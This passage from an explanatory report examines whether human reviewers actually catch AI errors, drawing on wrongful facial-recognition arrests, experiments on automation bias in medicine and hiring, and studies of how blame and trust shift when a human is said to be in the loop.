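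A blind second review needs no invented cases. The manager draws 100 recommendations that the first reviewers accepted and gives them to someone who decides each case from the file, without seeing the software's recommendation. A perfect second reviewer would disagree with about 17 of office B's acceptances and probably one or none of office A's. One with a 5% error rate would disagree about 20 times in office B and five or six times in office A, which is still a clear difference. If the second reviewer could see the recommendation, they might follow it as the first one did, and the two offices would look alike again.

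Neither method is unusual or especially time-consuming. In office B, 100 second reviews at ten minutes each would take less than 17 hours and would uncover a problem that affects about one decision in six.

### Comparing a suspect with the face the software chose

A check on a facial recognition match can fail even when the reviewer takes time and wants to get it right. Before the arrests of Alvi Choudhury in England and Angela Lipps in Tennessee, officers compared the suspect with a lookalike the software had supplied.

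Kimberlee Williams's case is better documented, because a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) quotes the investigators' paperwork. In December 2019 someone impersonated a customer at a bank in Montgomery County, Maryland, and withdrew money. The bank's investigator circulated an alert, and someone who responded used facial recognition and suggested Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. After her old arrest photographs were compared with the security footage, the investigator told the county police that Williams was the culprit.

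In April 2020 one detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". According to the ACLU, there is no sign that anyone carried one out. A second detective applied for charges, stating that by comparing the photographs "the writer confirmed that Williams is the suspect". He did not tell the court that the bank's lead had come from facial recognition. Williams was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail in two states before prosecutors in three counties dropped their cases.

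The ACLU represents Williams and wants the police to apologise and change their rules, so its letter is not neutral. But its main argument about the comparison doesn't depend on who makes it. The detective's check "confirmed" only that the software had found faces that look alike, which is what it is designed to do.

Searching a large collection of photographs makes the officer's check much weaker. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one innocent person in 10,000 looks enough like the suspect to convince a careful officer. If detectives find an innocent person through a bank record, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the officer will compare the faces and wrongly confirm the match. Now suppose the software searches a million photographs. About 100 innocent people in that collection would convince the officer, and the software is designed to put them at the top of its list. An officer who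 is just as careful as before will still wrongly confirm almost any of them.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. In Williams's case, people compared the photographs at the bank and again at the police department, and three counties brought charges. All of this went back to one search, though it may have looked like a growing body of evidence. The second review that would expose office B would not help here either, because an examiner who doesn't know the software's result but gets the photograph it selected is still looking at a face chosen for its resemblance to the suspect.

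A high override rate wouldn't show that human review prevents errors either. The ACLU notes that a facial recognition search sometimes returns hundreds of candidates. An officer who gets 200, rejects 199 and arrests the last one has overridden the software 99.5% of the time, slightly more often than the staff in Baltimore County. If the culprit's photograph was never in the database, the arrest is wrong no matter how many faces the officer rejected.

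Witnesses have the same difficulty as officers. Police have often put the software's candidate in a photo line-up, and the witness has picked that person. The ACLU counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in which a false match misled the people who later made the identification. In one case, Maryland transit police asked a man's probation officer to confirm a match. The probation officer confirmed it and later retracted the confirmation, but the police had already arrested the man.

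An independent check has to use information that doesn't come from the face. Williams's criminal record listed a job in Oklahoma, and her Facebook posts placed her there at the time of the crime. Phone or payment records could have helped confirm this. A detective could have checked where she had been without any expertise in facial recognition.

Montgomery County had no policy on facial recognition when it charged Williams. Its current policy calls for "additional, independently obtained evidence" before an arrest, but the ACLU objects that it doesn't rule out counting another look at the photographs as such evidence. Detroit's rules, which the city adopted after settling with another wrongly arrested man, Robert Williams, are more precise. Police there may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition lead and a human identification. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm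 that there is reliable evidence against the suspect from another source.

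## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Experimenters can measure the share of a system's errors that reviewers catch, which can't be worked out from an override log. They know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors or chose cases with a known outcome. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the reviewer's training or the time allowed, and see whether the share changes. Much of this work comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a later scan can show whether the reviewer or the system was right.

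### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

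Three doctors who didn't know each participant's group then scored the reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

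These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did not lower scores in the other three, scores in the affected cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among those who saw the flawed advice.

The trial is strong evidence against assuming that a professional who has taken a course will notice the errors. Deloitte told the Australian government that everyone on its team had been trained, including in checking outputs against sources, yet the team didn't catch the invented book. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and an untrained group might have done even worse.

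### Experience helps more with false alarms than with misses

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on expertise. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

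RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for a mammogram 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Out of 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, a very experienced radiologist would therefore have categorized five or six correctly, and an inexperienced one two or three. The very experienced group had only five members.

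These drops measure the difference between the radiologists' performance with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, and nobody in the experiment read the images without advice. Correct suggestions probably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been unaided, so the drops overstate the harm that wrong ones did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated.

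A newer experiment avoids both problems. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

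The software missed 14 cancers. When experienced readers worked alone, their median sensitivity, the share of these cancers they detected, was 71%, or ten of the 14. Six weeks later, when the same readers used the software, it fell to 39%, or five or six.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the false alarms with the software and only 21% without it, even though the software's marks on these healthy cases were wrong. This may be because each mark comes with a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score could reassure a reader who was already worried. In an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area in a healthy woman's images when they worked alone. With the software, which marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers marked anything.

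Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the software had not marked, their gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. This decline of about 6% is far smaller than the fall in detection. Either the few lost glances would have led to detection, or the readers looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Readers of brain scans show a similar pattern with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

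The samples are small, but the difference between misses and false alarms makes sense. An expert can examine a false alarm and reject it, but to catch a miss they have to search the whole image as thoroughly as if there were no software. The staff in Baltimore County who cancelled the gun alert within two minutes had the easier job of checking an alert, as would any professional who "reviews every alert" at the invented bank.

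Reviewers can also recognise an error without acting on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do next while seeing AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When they classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. An employer who tests only whether reviewers can see the right answer would miss these cases.

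### Recruiters and bankers who had been warned

No later test will show who was right about a hiring decision, and an accurate recommendation can still be discriminatory. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, designed an experiment around this problem. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

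About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group plainly that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems to the same small extent. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

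Even the system's weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system, the difference between men and women disappeared. With the generic system, professionals favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Neither the human decision-maker nor the warning kept the system's bias out of the results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes in its summary that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

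That conclusion is fair, but the payments complicate it. The generic hiring model predicted performance with 91% accuracy and the fair one with 85%, and most participants would have earned more by always following either system than by using their own judgement. The experiment rewarded anyone who followed the discriminatory advice and paid nothing for being fair. These incentives may be quite realistic, as the thirteen professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system, and reviewers can hardly catch errors if their employer hasn't decided what counts as an error.

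An American experiment found people much more willing to follow a biased system. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that favored candidates of certain races. The participants mirrored the models' bias even when it was moderate, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Because the experiments also differ in country and task, the comparison can't establish whether expertise or the warning they received explains the European professionals' greater resistance.

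### With and without a ten-second limit

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether haste is the main reason reviewers miss errors, in which case giving them more time would largely solve the problem. In the study, 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated by eye the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI system that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

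The percentage matters because one common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of this threshold as the true value. In 560 AI-assisted assessments, the experts switched to the system's side of the threshold 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. The 38 harmful switches made up about 7% of all assessments and were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. But the final estimates in these switches were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

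To see how hurry could enlarge errors without adding to their number, it helps to measure how far people move towards advice:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the true figure is 18%. An expert first estimates 20%, sees the system's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The expert has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the system's estimate, a weight of 0.5, and is now on the wrong side of the 25% line. On a closely related measure, the experts in the study averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In this example, those weights would give final estimates of 29.6% and 30.8%. Both are on the wrong side of the line, and the estimate made with the countdown is further from the true figure.

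That mechanism explains only part of the difference, since it adds about one point in this example and the observed gap was more than eight. The rest may be chance, because a gap of that size isn't statistically reliable with 19 errors in each group and a wide spread among them. The increase in the weight given to advice is stronger evidence because it draws on all the assessments. The split between 29 helpful and 38 harmful switches could also be chance, since a fair coin tossed 67 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Some experts would also have changed their minds after two weeks without seeing any AI estimate, but no group repeated the task unaided to show how many.

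The system's advice brought most of the experts' estimates closer to the truth, but it also made some correct ones wrong. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The unhurried experts made as many harmful switches as the hurried ones, which complicates the case for giving reviewers more time. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and bad advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to form an independent view, and people often don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. After this research, the participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

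These results don't justify a 1.2-second review. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells with a brief look, so a ten-second limit was tight but reasonable, whereas a doctor at Cigna would have needed minutes to open and read a patient's file. Rosbach and colleagues add that real time pressure comes from a backlog of cases, which may affect people differently from a countdown. Most reviews need a minimum amount of time, but an organisation that announces longer reviews has not shown that its reviewers will catch more errors.

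Changing what the reviewer sees, and when, may be more useful. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite research in which people relied on a system more if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Those who formed a view first and then consulted the system made more accurate decisions. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong but no better overall, presumably because the arguments also raised doubts about correct answers.

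### The price of disagreeing

Reviewers who have enough time may still avoid the extra work of disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten suggestions. The researchers varied whether the first three were all correct or all incorrect, whether participants who flagged an error also had to supply the correct figure, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

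Participants who had to supply the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The requirement gave people a reason not to find errors, though it seems a sensible way to get them fixed. This supports the worry about the British immigration software IPIC, which reportedly requires officials to explain rejecting its recommendation but not accepting it. The comparison is limited, though, because the participants were online volunteers paid for a short job looking up numbers, while IPIC's users are civil servants writing explanations. An employer could avoid some of the problem by letting reviewers flag an error with one click and having someone else correct it.

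The bonus had no consistent effect. Performance was best predicted by the participants' attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. This doesn't prove that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work, because nobody can assign attitudes at random and the sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

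Among the pathology experts, those with more years of experience gave the system's advice less weight. The measure of this weight fell by 0.06 with each step up the study's experience brackets, so an expert with over 15 years' experience would score 0.18 lower than one with under five. Experts also gave the advice more weight when they felt more confident in their AI-assisted answer. If an organisation asks its reviewers how sure they are, they may therefore report the most confidence in the cases where they relied on the system most.

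### Having to answer for a decision

The idea that accountability makes reviewers more careful goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues in 2000. Volunteers worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to miss problems the aid hadn't announced or to follow its wrong instructions.

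People still recommend accountability on this basis. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment did not test this. There seems to be no recent replication with a modern AI system. Beck and colleagues' experiment doesn't count as one because it used a bonus, and someone who misses a bonus loses a little money without having to explain anything to anyone.

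Skitka's volunteers also knew beforehand that they would have to account for their decisions, and they could see instruments that contradicted the aid. An organisation that names a reviewer after a failure provides neither condition. It also matters what reviewers are accountable for. The recruiters and bankers in the European interviews saw themselves as answerable to their employers, so they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines.

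### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

Reviewers overturn some correct outputs as well as catching errors, so their effect depends on both. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 1,000 cases from a mediocre system and from a good one.

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
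|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but slightly improves the first system's results and almost triples the second system's errors. If all errors count the same, this reviewer does more harm than good when the system is wrong in less than about 7.7% of cases.

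Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 in which people worked with AI. On average, the human and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Recchia and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that teams lost accuracy when they made decisions and gained when they created content. The combination beat both the person and the AI on tasks where people were better, but adding a person usually lowered performance where the AI was better.

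Requiring the team to do at least as well as the better of the two, the person or the system alone, is a demanding standard. If a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, the software 90% and the two together 85%, the team fails this test even though the patient is much better off than with the doctor alone. It is still the right comparison for a claim of human oversight, because the claim implies that the person adds something to the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, so the average loss may depend on the older studies.

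*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians, 24 of them residents, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some used only conventional resources, and others also had a language model. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it made little use of answers that were better than their own.

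Later trials are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have AI training or when the workflow is built for collaboration. But the trial in Pakistan suggests that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use good advice.

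Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit could have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

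A reviewer who spoils 49 minor decisions but prevents 12 wrongful arrests may be well worth having, even though average accuracy falls. An organisation that relies on this argument should be able to say which errors its reviewers are there to stop, and let them leave the rest alone.

### Experts doing their own jobs

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have good reason to accept whatever the system suggests. Two more used people with relevant expertise, but on tasks that didn't match their jobs.

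Three studies tested real experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias had also used experts on their own kind of work. (The counts of five, two and three add up to ten studies, not nine.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to check properly.

This is a serious objection to applying the laboratory results to a hospital or a bank, and it weakens the case for assuming that every human reviewer simply approves what the system produces. But seven studies are few, and studies with experts tend to be small because experts are hard to recruit, so they can easily fail to detect a real effect. The mammography experiments also used experienced professionals on familiar work, and they found large drops.

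The results differ less when they are all expressed as a share of all assessments. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% already includes the many assessments in which the system was right, while the mammography figures cover only cases where the advice was wrong. In Taib and colleagues' test, a fall of 32 percentage points on 14 missed cancers comes to about 4.5 extra misses, or 7.5% of the 60 cases a reader looked at. For Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists, a drop of 36.8 points on 12 of 40 images comes to 11% of the 40. These conversions are rough, but they are close to the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across several medical fields, according to Rosbach and colleagues.

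An organisation could thus truthfully say that AI advice misled its reviewers in only 7% of cases, even though they missed most of the cancers that the software missed. The second finding is the one that matters to a patient whose tumour the software has overlooked.

### Applying the results to a particular workplace

Experiments can show that a condition affects reviewers, because the researchers control who works under it. They can also disprove a general assumption, such as that long experience is enough to protect a reader from wrong suggestions. But they can't show why a particular reviewer missed a particular error. Some of the NHS readers missed cancers without software, so a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed might have missed it without the software too.

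Error rates from experiments are even harder to transfer to a workplace. The researchers gave participants wrong advice in 30% of the main mammography images, half of the Pakistani cases and 28 of the 60 NHS cases. They needed that many errors because they had so few participants. In a workplace where the system is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 a day meets about one error every two days. Long runs of correct outputs may make that reviewer more trusting than the participants were. But a doctor at work may also check more carefully, because missing a wrong diagnosis could harm a real patient. It is hard to know which difference matters more.

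Experiments also last only hours, while a reviewer's job lasts years. Over that time reviewers learn what happens to colleagues who fall behind and, if anyone tells them how their cases turned out, where a system tends to go wrong. The diagnostic trials used versions of GPT-4, but a reviewer in late 2026 is likely to be checking a newer system that makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to spot.

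A hospital could test its own readers by repeating Taib and colleagues' study with them. Median reading times in that study ran from 25 seconds for a case without prompts to 34 seconds for one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie, so a round of 60 cases would take roughly half an hour. Finding the cases is harder, because the hospital needs cancers that the software missed and that were found later. It would also have to repeat the test after a major software update, since the new version would miss different cancers.

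## Experiments on who gets the blame and the trust when a human is mentioned

Chiodo and colleagues warn that a human in the loop, who is meant to protect the public, can end up protecting the system instead by serving as its moral crumple zone. If public statements that mention a human offer this protection, they should change how people judge a failure. Critics tend not to separate three possible changes. People might blame the individual reviewer more, blame the organisation less, or trust the system more before anything has gone wrong. Any of these can happen alone. For example, customers of the invented bank could be furious with the contractor who clicked through 400 alerts and just as furious with the bank. The experiments offer fairly good evidence that people blame the reviewer more, partial evidence that they trust the system more, and weak evidence that they blame the organisation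 less.

### Blame for the person beside the machine

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to watch and intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the second driver swerved into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. In others, the main driver was about to hit someone and the second driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

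When only one driver erred, people blamed a human and a machine about equally. When both erred, people blamed the machine less. In the second of three studies, a fully autonomous car that hit a pedestrian got an average blame rating of 75.56. A car that made the same mistake while a human monitor failed to intervene got 59.50, and the monitor got about 70, going by the published regression. Those two ratings add up to more than 100, so the machine's rating did not fall because people were dividing a fixed amount of blame.

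The monitor in these stories could have stepped in and didn't, so some blame was reasonable, and the result can't be applied to a reviewer with 72 seconds and a risk score. It also disappeared in a third study, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, but the story did not establish whose fault it was. In four studies of 296 to 602 people, participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. The gap was 11 points even when the harm was only a filing error. People who imagined being the employee also assigned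 themselves more responsibility when working with an AI. In one of the studies, their ratings averaged 58.85 with an AI teammate and 48.49 with a human one.

Autonomy was the explanation that best fitted the answers. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently than the person did, so they held the person more responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

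A third team, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), found no extra blame for humans in *Who's to Blame?*. People blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This may not conflict with the other results, because Awad and colleagues also found equal treatment when it was clear that only one driver had erred. They found extra blame for humans when both drivers had erred or when nobody could tell who had. Organisations usually make their first statements while the cause is still unclear, which is when mentioning the reviewer would matter most.

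### Jurors and the radiologist who overruled the software

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the story mentioned no AI, just over 56% of participants found the radiologist liable. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

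Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they learned an error rate for the AI. Some of those who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people who don't know the error rate tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

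These reactions give a reviewer a reason to agree with the software, because jurors are more lenient toward a radiologist who wrongly agrees with it than toward one who wrongly overrules it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found something similar about treatment advice in a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults. Physicians lowered their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care did not protect them to a similar degree. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied the question for legal systems in which court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, decide such cases.

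Bernstein's group then varied how the radiologist reviewed the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reuses the brain-bleed case, with an AI that correctly flagged the scan and a radiologist who saw no bleeding. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the single-read group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. In the double-read group, 52.9% did, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, which compares this with 56.3% when no AI was involved. The 56.3% figure seems to come from the earlier experiment, because all 282 participants in the new one were assigned to one of the two reading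 conditions.

The radiologist had overruled the AI, so AuntMinnie can't be right that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" an AI finding. The single-read radiologist lacked an independent first look.

The patient's brain damage and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, but changing what the radiologist saw and when moved the result by 22 percentage points. A hospital that says only "a radiologist reviewed the scan" leaves out the kind of detail that could protect its radiologist. AJMC notes, however, that nobody knows whether the double read reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

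### Whether the organisation gets off more lightly

The jurors in these radiology cases judged only the radiologist, so their answers can't show whether the hospital or the software company benefited. Awad and colleagues come closer to showing this, because their rating for the machine combined blame for the car with blame for the company that made it. The drop in that rating from 75.56 to 59.50 suggests that a human monitor's mistake protects the manufacturer to some extent, but the combined rating doesn't show how much of the drop was in blame for the company.

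*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests where people shift blame when they can no longer assign it to an AI. In the experiment, 199 American mock jurors received stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. They divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the blame again.

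Three jurors started from the same split in the manuscript story and ended up with very different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who assigned the company 55% of the blame held it fully responsible for its AI. The one who assigned it 47% increased everyone's share proportionally. The one who assigned it 30% reduced the company's share and raised the victim's from 10% to 25%, which would reduce the victim's compensation in most American states.

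In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. That figure includes judgments that divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to the blame they already had. If proportional division is the fair baseline, the user or victim got more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. The users in these stories prompted the AI and were not company-appointed reviewers. Still, companies evidently don't inherit all the blame people assign to their software. One juror who gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting files saw no reason to blame the company separately, so a company may avoid some blame even without pointing to a human.

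Senior people in an organisation may also benefit from having staff between them and the AI. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises a study by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński on ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation got more blame than managers who relied on a human team that had used AI. This study probably comes closest to testing whether human reviewers shield the person in charge, though it looked at blame for managers, not firms.

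Consumer research gives organisations a reason not to mention a human. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) compared how people reacted to a company when its algorithm made a mistake and when its staff made the same mistake. In one experiment with 403 adults, an investment firm had lost its customers' money. Participants' attitude to the firm averaged 4.55 when a program was at fault and 3.63 when a manager was. In another, people could donate up to 150 cents of their pay to charity through a company that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave about 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

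These results suggest that a firm may lose more goodwill by blaming an employee than by blaming its software. Dr Noble blamed "human error" for the false diagnoses in a London patient's record, which could therefore have lost the health service more sympathy than blaming the AI tool would have. But the effect might differ if a firm blames a freelancer or a customer, because the person at fault in the experiments worked for the company.

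People's leniency toward algorithms also shrank or reversed when the algorithm had human features, learned from data, did a task that calls for personal judgement, or interacted with customers. In a study of 328 students, a clothing retailer's automated stylist got no more leniency than a human stylist if it worked with customers to choose their clothes. Modern chatbots meet most of these conditions, so the leniency found in 2021 may not extend to them.

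Srinivasan and Abi also tested how people respond to promises of more supervision. After an algorithm let advertisers target antisemites in 2017, Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg said, "we're adding more human review and oversight to our automated processes". The researchers told 368 adults about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars over a cruise-control defect, and blamed either an algorithm or employees. Participants then read that the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision. When the algorithm was blamed, attitudes to the company averaged 4.13 with the promise of human supervision and 4.71 with the promise of technological supervision. When employees were blamed, the averages were 4.63 and 4.15 respectively. People may prefer a remedy that matches the cause.

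The experiment doesn't fully support Srinivasan's advice to companies, quoted in McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, that "if you're using humans, it may be wiser to not publicize it". Every participant read some promise of supervision, so the experiment didn't test whether promising more human supervision is worse than saying nothing. The promises were also about future supervision, and people might react differently to a claim that a human had already checked the faulty output. And the story didn't separate algorithmic and human causes well, since participants who read that an algorithm was at fault rated the cause 4.92 out of 7 for being algorithmic and 4.54 for being human.

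So a promise of more human review can be less popular than the alternative, but no one has shown that it backfires outright. The advice would also be bad for the public, since outsiders can't check a review they don't know about.

### Trust before anything goes wrong

Organisations also mention human oversight to get people to accept a system in the first place. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether this works with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. The participants predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, and chose whether to use an algorithm's estimate or another person's. They knew the two sources were equally accurate on average. When participants had to hand the decision over completely, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimate before submitting it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points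 more often.

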